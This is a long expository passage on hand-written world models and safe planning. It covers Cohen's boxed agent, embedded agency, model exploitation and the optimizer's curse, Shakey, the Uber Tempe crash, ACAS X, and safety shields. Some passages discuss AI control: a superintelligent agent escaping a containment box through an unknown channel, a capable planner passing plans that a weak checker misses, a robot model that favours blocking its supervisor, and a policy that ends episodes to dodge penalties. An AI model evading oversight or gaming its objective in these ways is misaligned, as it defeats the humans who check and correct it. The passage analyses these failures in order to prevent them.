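The room Cohen sketched is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum around each inner box, a metal cage to block radio signals, and explosives that go off if air leaks into a vacuum. A commenter still would not trust it with a superintelligent system, which might send information out in a way that physicists don't know about. Cohen answered that this is very unlikely, and that people should shut down the agent or change the room if they ever discover such a channel.

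Finally, the safety theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes benign, so it doesn't rule out something irreversible happening first. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on, from episodes the mentor leads, that opening the door ends the reward. They think this will happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but they admit that this argument is informal. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives some idea of the time scales. Its upper limit on how much the agent will consult the mentor is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true world. If that probability is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the limit is a million times higher.

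### An agent smaller than its world

Putting the agent into its own model is hard, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model in its memory, so the part describing the agent alone would be as big as the agent. The agent must therefore leave things out. This means the true world is not among the possibilities it considers, which undermines many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning. AIXI avoids this problem only by being far larger than any world it might be in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that even AIXI fails if its world contains a second AIXI, because no program it considers can compute what the other will do.

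An agent that is part of its own model faces a logical problem as well as the problem of size. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0. It then takes the five, which makes the statement about the ten true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true, and this fact can itself be proved. Löb's theorem says that any claim with this property is provable, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the five. An agent that stands outside its world avoids this problem because its model takes the action as an input and contains no facts about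 which action the agent will choose.

Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions along with its observations, as though one process produced both. They considered about the simplest environment possible, in which the reward always equals the action, and proved that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. They do not know whether it would ever choose those sequences itself. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

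Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised in 2015. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that have access to the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. The agent can then include agents like itself among the things it models, and a computer can approximate the result more and more closely. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. A warehouse robot has limited computing power, so its designers still have to decide how much of the robot to leave out of its model, and protect those parts by other means.

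## What happens when the planner exploits the model's errors?

Every hand-written model leaves things out, so some of its predictions will be wrong. These errors add up over a long plan. They also influence which plan the agent picks, because a plan is more likely to rank first if the model's score for it is too high. Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for choosing a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it, and an ordinary search for the highest score is enough to cause this.

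### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If the warehouse robot takes one step per second and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for 10,000 steps (just under three hours) is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The robot's actual chance of staying safe may be much higher, since many model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A 99% guarantee over the same period would need an ε of about 1 in a million.

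The simulation lemma limits how far the reward that a model predicts can be from the reward the agent really gets. Kearns and Singh proved it in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, to work out how much experience an agent needs before it can trust a model it has learned. The lemma applies equally to models that people write. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with explicit constants:

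|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward a policy actually earns from state s, and V̂(s) is the total the model predicts for that policy. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the model's expected rewards. ε_T is the largest error in its transition probabilities, summed over all possible next states. Half of ε_T is the share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states.

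Suppose the model gets every reward right, so ε_R is 0, but misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step, so ε_T is 0.002. With a γ of 0.99, the agent in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead and can earn at most 100 points. The prediction can be off by up to 0.99 × 0.002 / (2 × 0.01²) = 9.9 points. With a γ of 0.999, the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead, and the limit on the error is 999 points out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing. A horizon ten times as long makes the limit about a hundred times as large, because there are more steps at which the model can be wrong and more reward to lose each time.

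Lobel and Parr showed that this formula overstates the damage in long plans because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Their limit is 9.0 points in the first case and about 500 in the second, and they proved that no tighter one is possible. The worst case occurs, for example, when a robot's model leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance, at every step, that its wheels jam for good. With a γ of 0.99, the model predicts 100 points, but the robot gets 91 on average.

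An agent that picks the plan that scores best in a wrong model can lose up to twice the limit, or about 18 points here, because the model's score may be too low for the plan that is really best and too high for the chosen one.

### Why searching makes it worse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose a planner compares many equally good plans, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The plan with the highest score is usually one with a large positive error.

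*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations, in which the highest-rated of three plans is overrated by 0.85σ on average, and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54σ. For larger searches, *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the average for N plans is at most σ√(2 ln N).

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner | Upper limit, σ√(2 ln N) |
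|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

The number of plans grows quickly with their length. A robot with four choices at each step has about a million plans of ten steps. Many of these plans share steps and therefore errors. Smith and Winkler point out that this reduces the disappointment, because an error that raises every score equally does not affect the choice. They also found less disappointment when the true values of the options were further apart.

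The planner's choice doesn't matter if all the plans are equally good, but problems arise when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose the warehouse robot compares familiar plans, which are worth 10 points and have errors with a σ of 1, with strange plans, which are worth nothing and have errors with a σ of 5. With ten plans of each kind, the largest overestimate averages about 1.54σ, so the best familiar plan scores about 11.5 and the best strange one about 7.7, and the robot usually picks a familiar plan. With a thousand of each, the best scores are about 13.2 and 16.2, so the robot usually picks a worthless plan, even though the model is the same and the search is more thorough.

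In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world. They proved that when an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and trivial cases in which every policy has the same value. Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies does not prevent this.

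This definition also covers intended disagreements. When the designers of the warehouse robot cut the link from the door to the supervisor, they made the model rank normal work above blocking the door, while the full model ranks blocking the door higher. Holtman's planning worlds are deliberately exploitable in this sense. Designers therefore still have to find out how large the wrong rankings are and whom they hurt, because the theorem doesn't show this.

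### A fish that flutters and a robot that falls

Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace the problem to robotics and control research in the mid-1990s, although "model exploitation" became a standard term only after 2018. The problem affects both hand-written and learned models. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a control policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger people nearby.

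The flawed model in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) was hand-written. The researchers wanted to train a soft robotic fish in simulation. They modeled the water with simple equations, fitting fifteen coefficients to recorded swims. Thrust in these equations depends only on the tail's speed at that instant, so a stroke a tenth of the size at ten times the frequency gives the same thrust. The equations leave out the swirls of water from earlier strokes, which real fish push against.

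When a learning agent controlled the motor directly, it settled on a tiny, rapid flutter that nobody had tested in water. The researchers tried capping the motor's speed, but the agent made the strokes smaller and more frequent to reach the same speed. Smoothing the commands pushed the frequency even higher. They then let the agent choose only the shape and rhythm of a regular stroke, and capped its frequency to keep the fish within the range in which they had fitted the equations. The trained policy worked on the real fish without further tuning, and in a pool it came within five centimetres of a fixed target in 11 of 22 attempts.

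Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail in real water, but their experiments do not prove that it would. They also discovered after the trials that their model treated the motor as almost instantaneous and perfectly stiff, while the real one was slow and weak. The fish swam anyway, so even a large error does not have to ruin a plan.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned model instead of a hand-written one. The model is a neural network that predicts how ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move. Singh trained new versions of the network on 200 seconds of recorded walking, trained control policies inside them, and tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. Policies from three of the new networks had expected rewards of 3.79 to 5.13 points, compared with 2.07 for a policy from the originally released network. The simulated robot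 fell in every test of the policies from those three networks and in 10% of tests of the policy from the original.

The recording contained no falls, so the new networks almost never predicted one. The policies had also moved into situations unlike anything in the recording. By Singh's measure, the policies were about seven times as far from the recorded data as the robot's original policy.

More accurate predictions did not fix this. Singh trained the originally released network further on data from the test simulator. All 18 resulting networks predicted ordinary walking better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies from 13 of them failed. Tests of this kind measure the average error in recorded situations, whereas the bounds of Dalrymple and colleagues and of Kearns and Singh require a limit on the error in whatever situations the plan leads to. A low test error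 therefore can't be used in either formula.

Hand-written physics has hidden errors too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can that overlaps the wall of a basket and shoots off at 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it. No policy was exploiting that error, but one rewarded for moving cans might learn to. Hand-written equations do have an advantage, because the people who write them often know where they stop being reliable. Maloney and colleagues knew which frequencies they had tested and could keep the fish within them, whereas Singh had to find out afterwards where the networks went wrong.

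### When the planner knows more than the checker

A hand-written model can also check plans that another system proposes. That system may know a lot about the world even if it has no explicit world model. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that others can extract this model from the agent's behaviour.

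The theorem applies to an agent that is given goals of up to n consecutive sub-goals and achieves each goal with at least 1 − f times the best possible chance of success, where f is its failure rate. The agent's choices are enough to estimate the probability of every transition. For small f and large n, the error in these estimates scales roughly as f/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

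In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, only one of which it can achieve. Suppose an inspector wants to know how slippery a square on the warehouse floor is. The inspector tells the robot to cross it a hundred times and lets it commit in advance either to slipping at most k times or to slipping more than k times. A competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when k is about 30, the inspector can infer that the chance of slipping is about 30%, without looking inside the robot.

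Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not learn a model. The main theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite, unchanging environment. Even then, the agent may be ignorant of very rare events, which may matter a great deal for safety.

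A system that can plan a week's work in a real warehouse has probably learned a lot about forklifts, shift changes and the people who work there. A checker with five hand-written variables has no information about these. It may approve a plan even when the proposing system could predict that the plan would hurt someone, because its approval means only that the plan is safe with respect to those five variables. This can happen even if the proposing system isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it looks for the highest-scoring plan that the checker will approve, the optimizer's curse applies to the checker's mistakes as well. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that safety specifications have to be more accurate when the system they constrain is good at planning.

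Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a possible solution. People could extract the more capable system's model and use it to check the system's plans, and this model would improve as the system did. So far, though, they have extracted models only from agents in very small environments. An inspector also has to phrase the test goals in terms of states, and will leave out anything they haven't thought of, such as forklifts.

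### Trusting the model less

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate. Suppose the robot knows before planning that its plans are worth 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. By Bayes' rule, it should move a strange plan's score halfway back towards 5, and a familiar plan's score only a twenty-sixth of the way. The strange plan drops from 16.2 points to 10.6 and the familiar one from 13.2 to 12.9, so the robot picks the familiar plan. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. The correction works only if the robot knows which of its scores are unreliable.

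A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. With a penalty of 2σ, the familiar plan would score 11.2 and the strange one 6.2. Researchers often estimate a learned model's uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. In Singh's tests, this measure was a good guide to which predictions were worse, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

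Kearns and Singh used a stricter kind of pessimism. Their model sends the agent to a dead end with zero reward whenever it leaves the states it knows well. An agent that plans for reward in this model avoids unfamiliar states. It would also never learn anything new, so their algorithm sometimes plans to reach the unfamiliar states instead. Exploring this way is reasonable in a simulation, but it could be dangerous in a warehouse full of people.

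Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of models and chooses the plan with the best worst case:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum of V_m(π) over all models m in the set

Robust planning suits hand-written models because people can list what they are unsure about without assigning probabilities. Suppose a robot can use a fast aisle, where it delivers ten parcels if the floor is dry and two if it is wet, or a slow aisle, where it delivers seven either way. A robust planner takes the slow aisle because its worst case is better. On a dry day, the robot therefore delivers three fewer parcels than it could have. The guarantee of seven parcels holds only if one of the models in the set is accurate, and adding more models does not help if they all leave out forklifts.

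Designers can also shorten the horizon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any step, and let t be the largest mistake in ranking that the designers will accept. A mistake is larger than t if the model prefers one policy by more than t points and the real world prefers the other by more than t. No such mistake is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

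H = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/δ)] / 2

If δ is 0.001 and t is one point (the most the agent can earn in a single step), H is about 33 steps. H is roughly √(t/δ), so planning twice as far ahead requires a model four times as accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner with a learned model whose predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones on a test task. Its developers think this was probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

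Planning only 33 steps ahead makes the robot less likely to exploit its model's errors, but the robot also misses any danger 40 steps away. A checker such as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has to look further ahead than the planner.

Limiting the search also helps, but less than you might expect. Cutting it from a million plans to a thousand reduces the average overrating only from 4.86σ to 3.24σ, and the robot may miss the best plan. It usually helps more to rule out the kinds of plan that the model predicts poorly, as Maloney and colleagues did with the fish, although the fish then can't discover a good stroke outside the tested range.

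People can also look for errors before an agent finds them. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), one AI agent writes simulations and others check them, including an adversarial agent that tries to break each simulation using only moves the robot is allowed to make. These checks happen before any robot trains in the simulation, so that an exploit does not become learned behaviour. An audit like this can miss an error that a longer or more capable search would find.

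### When caution stops the robot

Suppose the designers of the robust warehouse robot worry about collisions and add a third model to the set. In this model, someone is always kneeling out of sight in the robot's path, and the robot loses 100 points if it hits them.

| Plan | Dry floor | Wet floor | Someone out of sight | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast aisle | 10 | 2 | −90 or lower | −90 or lower |
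| Slow aisle | 7 | 7 | −93 | −93 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now waits, however unlikely the third model is, because robust planning ignores probabilities. A robust planner does nothing when every other action has a worse worst case. A pessimistic planner does nothing when, for every useful action, the penalty for uncertainty is larger than the reward. The designers can get the robot moving again by removing the third model, giving it a probability, or adding a sensor that can detect people on the floor, but only the sensor helps the robot tell whether someone is there.

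Some of Singh's walking policies stopped in much the same way. One of the new simulators subtracted a penalty whenever its networks disagreed, and a policy trained in it stood still. Singh also compared the original network with eight compressed copies, training two policies in each. All four policies from the two most damaged copies also stood still and never fell. Singh first compared the simulators using a reward that ranked these two copies third and fourth out of nine. Singh then introduced a score for following walking commands, on which standing still earns 0.069 and the robot's original policy earns 0.942.

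In another simulator, the penalty for disagreement outweighed anything the robot could earn by walking. The policy trained there learned to end each simulated episode after one step to avoid further penalties. Its walking score in the physics tests was 0.000, worse than standing still. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in training the simulator. A penalty meant to make an agent cautious can therefore also give it a reason to end the task as quickly as possible, which for a walking robot may mean falling over.

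## What has robotics shown about hand-written models?

Roboticists have planned in hand-written models since the 1960s and have applied some of them to real buildings, roads and aircraft. The best-known early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a large stationary computer controlled it by radio.

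### Shakey and its prepared rooms

Shakey's world model was a list of logical statements about rooms, doors, walls, objects and the robot itself. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) includes a model with 170 statements, covering six rooms, a hallway and three boxes. A program called STRIPS used the model to search for a series of actions that would make a goal true. People wrote an operator for each action, such as blocking a door with a box. The operator listed what had to be true beforehand and which statements the action would remove from the model or add to it.

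| Part of the operator | Contents |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot and the box are in the same room, the box is pushable, and the door is unblocked and joins this room to another |
| Statements to delete | The old positions of the robot and the box, whatever they were next to, and "the door is unblocked" |
| Statements to add | "The box blocks the door" and "the robot is next to the box" |

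STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) mostly works backwards from the goal. It looks for an operator that adds a statement the goal requires, then treats that operator's preconditions as new goals. Suppose someone asks Shakey to block a door with box 2. The operator above fits, but the robot has to be in the room with the box, so STRIPS looks for an operator that moves the robot between rooms. It continues until it reaches a step the robot can take immediately. The finished plan has five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

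These plans could work because SRI had made the rooms fit the model. The objects were plain blocks and wedges in red, grey or white. SRI gave up black because the range-finder needed some reflected light. Pale walls and evenly spaced lamps nearly eliminated shadows, and SRI chose floor tiles without visible markings. Even so, the camera picked up the tiles' texture at steep angles, which caused false alarms. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day, Shakey could plan and carry out a task of this kind over several hours.

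The model also labelled each room as known or unknown. Only the "mystery room" was unknown, and the software relied on Shakey never meeting a new object anywhere else. Nilsson describes a planned experiment in which the researchers would put a box in Shakey's way in that room. They expected the vision program to find the box and add it to the model, assuming "perhaps optimistically" that the robot could push it. A program that monitored the plan would then find another route to the same goal.

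An extra box in a known room would have caused more confusion. When Shakey bumped into something there, its software took a picture of a landmark and corrected the robot's estimate of its own position, rather than looking for a new object. That is sensible if new objects cannot exist. The robot would still have stopped, because a reflex normally kept it from moving while a cat-whisker was touching something.

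### What stays the same when the robot acts

When Shakey pushes a box, nearly everything else stays where it is. A logical system cannot conclude this without explicit rules. An earlier problem solver by Cordell Green, for example, needed a rule stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. With eight actions and twenty kinds of fact, such a program could need up to 160 of these rules, and after every step it might have to prove again that a box was still in place. Researchers call this the frame problem.

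Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it by convention. An operator lists only the facts that change, and STRIPS leaves all the others unchanged. This greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, but if a model's writer forgets a side effect, it never happens in the model. If the box drags a cable along, the cable in the model stays where it was. Nothing in the model leads a planner to avoid the side effect, just as nothing led the warehouse robot with the cut link to avoid shutting its supervisor out.

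A worked example in Nilsson and Fikes shows how easily a rule can be left out. A robot has to move object B from place b to place k and get object C out of place c. STRIPS plans to walk to c, push C to b, and then push B from b to k. Pushing C to b puts the robot in position to push B, but B is still at b when C arrives. The example has a rule that one object cannot be in two places, but no rule that two objects cannot be in one place. The plan works if b is a large area, but if b has room for only one object, C runs into B. The planner did not need to be powerful to find a plan that relied on the absence of a rule.

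A related difficulty is that nobody can list every precondition for an action to succeed, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy named the qualification problem. The box might be full of books, the floor might be wet, or someone might be leaning on the other side of the door. The word "pushable" covers some of these cases, but somebody still has to decide when it applies, and Shakey's software treated every new box as pushable.

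Shakey's designers relied on monitoring the plan as it ran and changing it when something went wrong. This works if the robot can detect the failure and the failure does no lasting damage. When a box won't move, the robot may lose only some time. But if the box won't move because a person is behind it, pushing could injure them, so the robot has to check before it pushes.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the central model was the problem. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed building a robot from separate activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection between sensing and movement. In one design, a bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, a second makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. The layers do not use a shared description of the room.

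Such a robot largely avoids the frame problem because it looks again instead of working out what has stayed the same. If someone moves a chair, the robot has no stored position to correct. Brooks reports that several of these robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices, whereas SRI had to prepare the rooms for Shakey.

Critics often took Brooks to be rejecting every kind of representation. A later review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply to them and his more specific objection to traditional AI. Brooks thought the field had come to expect an objective model of the world with a separate entry for each object, which the robot must track and identify over time. A robot that depends on such entries can go wrong whenever it mixes them up.

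But a robot that only reacts to the present cannot plan to fetch a box from another room and block a door with it, because that requires taking account of things it cannot currently sense and actions it has not yet taken. Nor could it plan to keep its supervisor out, because nothing in it predicts that the supervisor would come, though it could still stop in the doorway by accident. Its designers also have no predictions to inspect, so they have to test it to learn how it behaves.

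### The Tempe crash, second by second

A car on a public road has to predict where other people are going, not just react to where they are. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

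The software sorted each object into one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. The software set no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk or for objects in the "other" category, and it treated the "other" objects as standing still. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software also stopped using an object's history whenever it changed the object's category.

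| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
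| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the software tracked her until the crash, but it never predicted that she would cross. Each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no past. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car.

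The labels were wrong throughout, but wrong labels alone need not have led to the crash. Whatever the label, the pedestrian's successive positions showed something moving sideways towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change mattered most.

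The old model could represent someone crossing in the middle of a block. If the software had kept labelling her a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her speed, even without assigning her a goal. The model therefore depended on the perception system to assign the right label and keep it, and had no safe way to handle a label that kept changing.

Uber had also foreseen that people might jaywalk, but it did not give the software a goal for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber trained operators for this.

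Treating an unknown object as stationary resembles the STRIPS convention that anything an operator does not mention stays the same. That assumption was usually correct in SRI's rooms, because little moved except the robot and whatever it pushed. On a road, an object that the software can't identify may well be moving. A nondeterministic model would have included that possibility, and the planner would have had to find a plan that was safe even if the object was moving.

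### The brakes and the operator

Better predictions could have given the car several more seconds. A separate decision about braking determined what happened in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow by more than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

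By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 miles per hour when the software detected the emergency. It hit her at 39. If it had begun braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 35. The improvement is small because the brakes would not have reached full force before impact. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Under the new limit, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour.

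Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Stopping suddenly can also cause an accident. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

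Volvo had also installed its own braking system in the car at the factory. Uber's software switched that system off whenever it took control of the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

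Finally, the operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and a phone in the car was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. It names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The model's errors were serious, but they became fatal because other protections were switched off or restricted and the operator was distracted.

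### Aircraft that have to miss each other

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses a hand-written model of a much smaller world. It warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises changes in vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) lists its 16 advisories, which range from "do not descend" to an order to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more. A seventeenth output means no action is needed.

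Even this problem is hard. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that the sensors are noisy and that pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond. The designers described the encounter as a Markov decision process, the framework that the warehouse robot also uses. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the designers turned this model into advice:

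1. They divide the possible situations into a grid.
2. They give near collisions a large negative score and give actions a small one.
3. Dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, finds the value of every action at every grid point.
4. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid points, estimates the values between them, and picks the action with the highest value, with some extra rules of thumb.

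The penalties for near collisions and advisories determine how readily the system warns the pilot. If a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 1, the system issues an advisory only when doing so lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty for advisories would mean fewer unnecessary warnings but a little more risk.

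*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports dramatically fewer nuisance alerts and improved safety after billions of hours of simulated flight. It gives no figures for either improvement. Simulations can cover far more encounters than test flights could, but the simulated aircraft and pilots behave only as someone has modelled them.

An earlier version of the method modeled a pilot who responds to every alert in the same predictable way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently. An aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet per minute gains about 42 feet each second, so if the pilot starts the climb five seconds later than the model predicts, the aircraft ends up about 200 feet too low. Aviation authorities define a near mid-air collision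 as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so a five-second delay could cause one. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modeled a set of possible pilot responses and their probabilities instead of a single response.

Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice against a second hand-written model, which describes the aircraft's continuous motion with equations instead of a grid. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near collision, and proved that it was safe. They then compared these regions with the advice from a working version of ACAS X. Some of the advice conflicted with the theorem. A later comparison with the table of scores showed that parts of the table were provably safe and found counterexamples in other parts.

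The system's own optimisation could not reveal these cases. Dynamic programming finds the best action under the model at each grid point, but real aircraft fly between the points. The optimisation also weighs outcomes by probability, so it may accept a small risk that a worst-case proof does not allow. A conflict is therefore not always a mistake, but it gives engineers a reason to examine that piece of advice. The table is also far harder to read than the hand-written model used to produce it.

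ACAS X can leave out almost everything about the world and still be useful because aircraft follow well-understood physics, few variables matter, and the system can only recommend a vertical speed. The other pilot's intentions are harder to model. The 2021 work treats the encounter as a game, in which the other pilot may choose how to fly instead of holding a fixed course.

### Safety layers over learned controllers

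Engineers can also put a small hand-written model between a learned controller and the motors. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does this for systems that move in discrete steps. Let Post(s, a) be the set of all states that the model lists as possible after action a in state s. To build the shield, an algorithm starts with W₀, the states that meet the safety specification, and repeatedly removes those from which the system could be forced out:

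W_(i+1) = all states s in W_i for which some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ W_i

When nothing more drops out, the remaining set is W. The shield allows action a in state s only if

Post(s, a) ⊆ W

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by one square per step or keep it the same, and then it moves. From a speed of 3, it needs at least 2 + 1 = 3 free squares to stop. If it has five, keeping its speed would leave only two, so the shield blocks that move. Slowing to 2 is allowed because it leaves three free squares, and the robot then needs only one. With six free squares, the robot may stay at 3 for one more step.

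The result depends heavily on which possibilities the model includes. If the designers add the possibility that braking fails at any step, the worst case is that it fails every time. W then contains only states in which the robot is already standing still, so the shield never lets it move towards the wall.

A control barrier function applies the same idea to continuous motion. Designers write a function h(x) that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. The motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the command to the motors. The layer accepts a command only if

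∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The condition limits how fast h can shrink to a rate proportional to h itself, so h can approach zero but not cross it. If the learned controller outputs a command that breaks the condition, the layer substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least one metre from a person. If d is the distance between them in metres, h = d − 1. With α set to 0.5 per second, a robot moving at speed v towards a stationary person has to satisfy v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 1). It may approach at up to 2 metres per second from five metres away, at up to 1 metre per second from three metres, and not at all from one metre. If the controller commands 1.5 metres per second from three metres away, the layer reduces the speed to 1.

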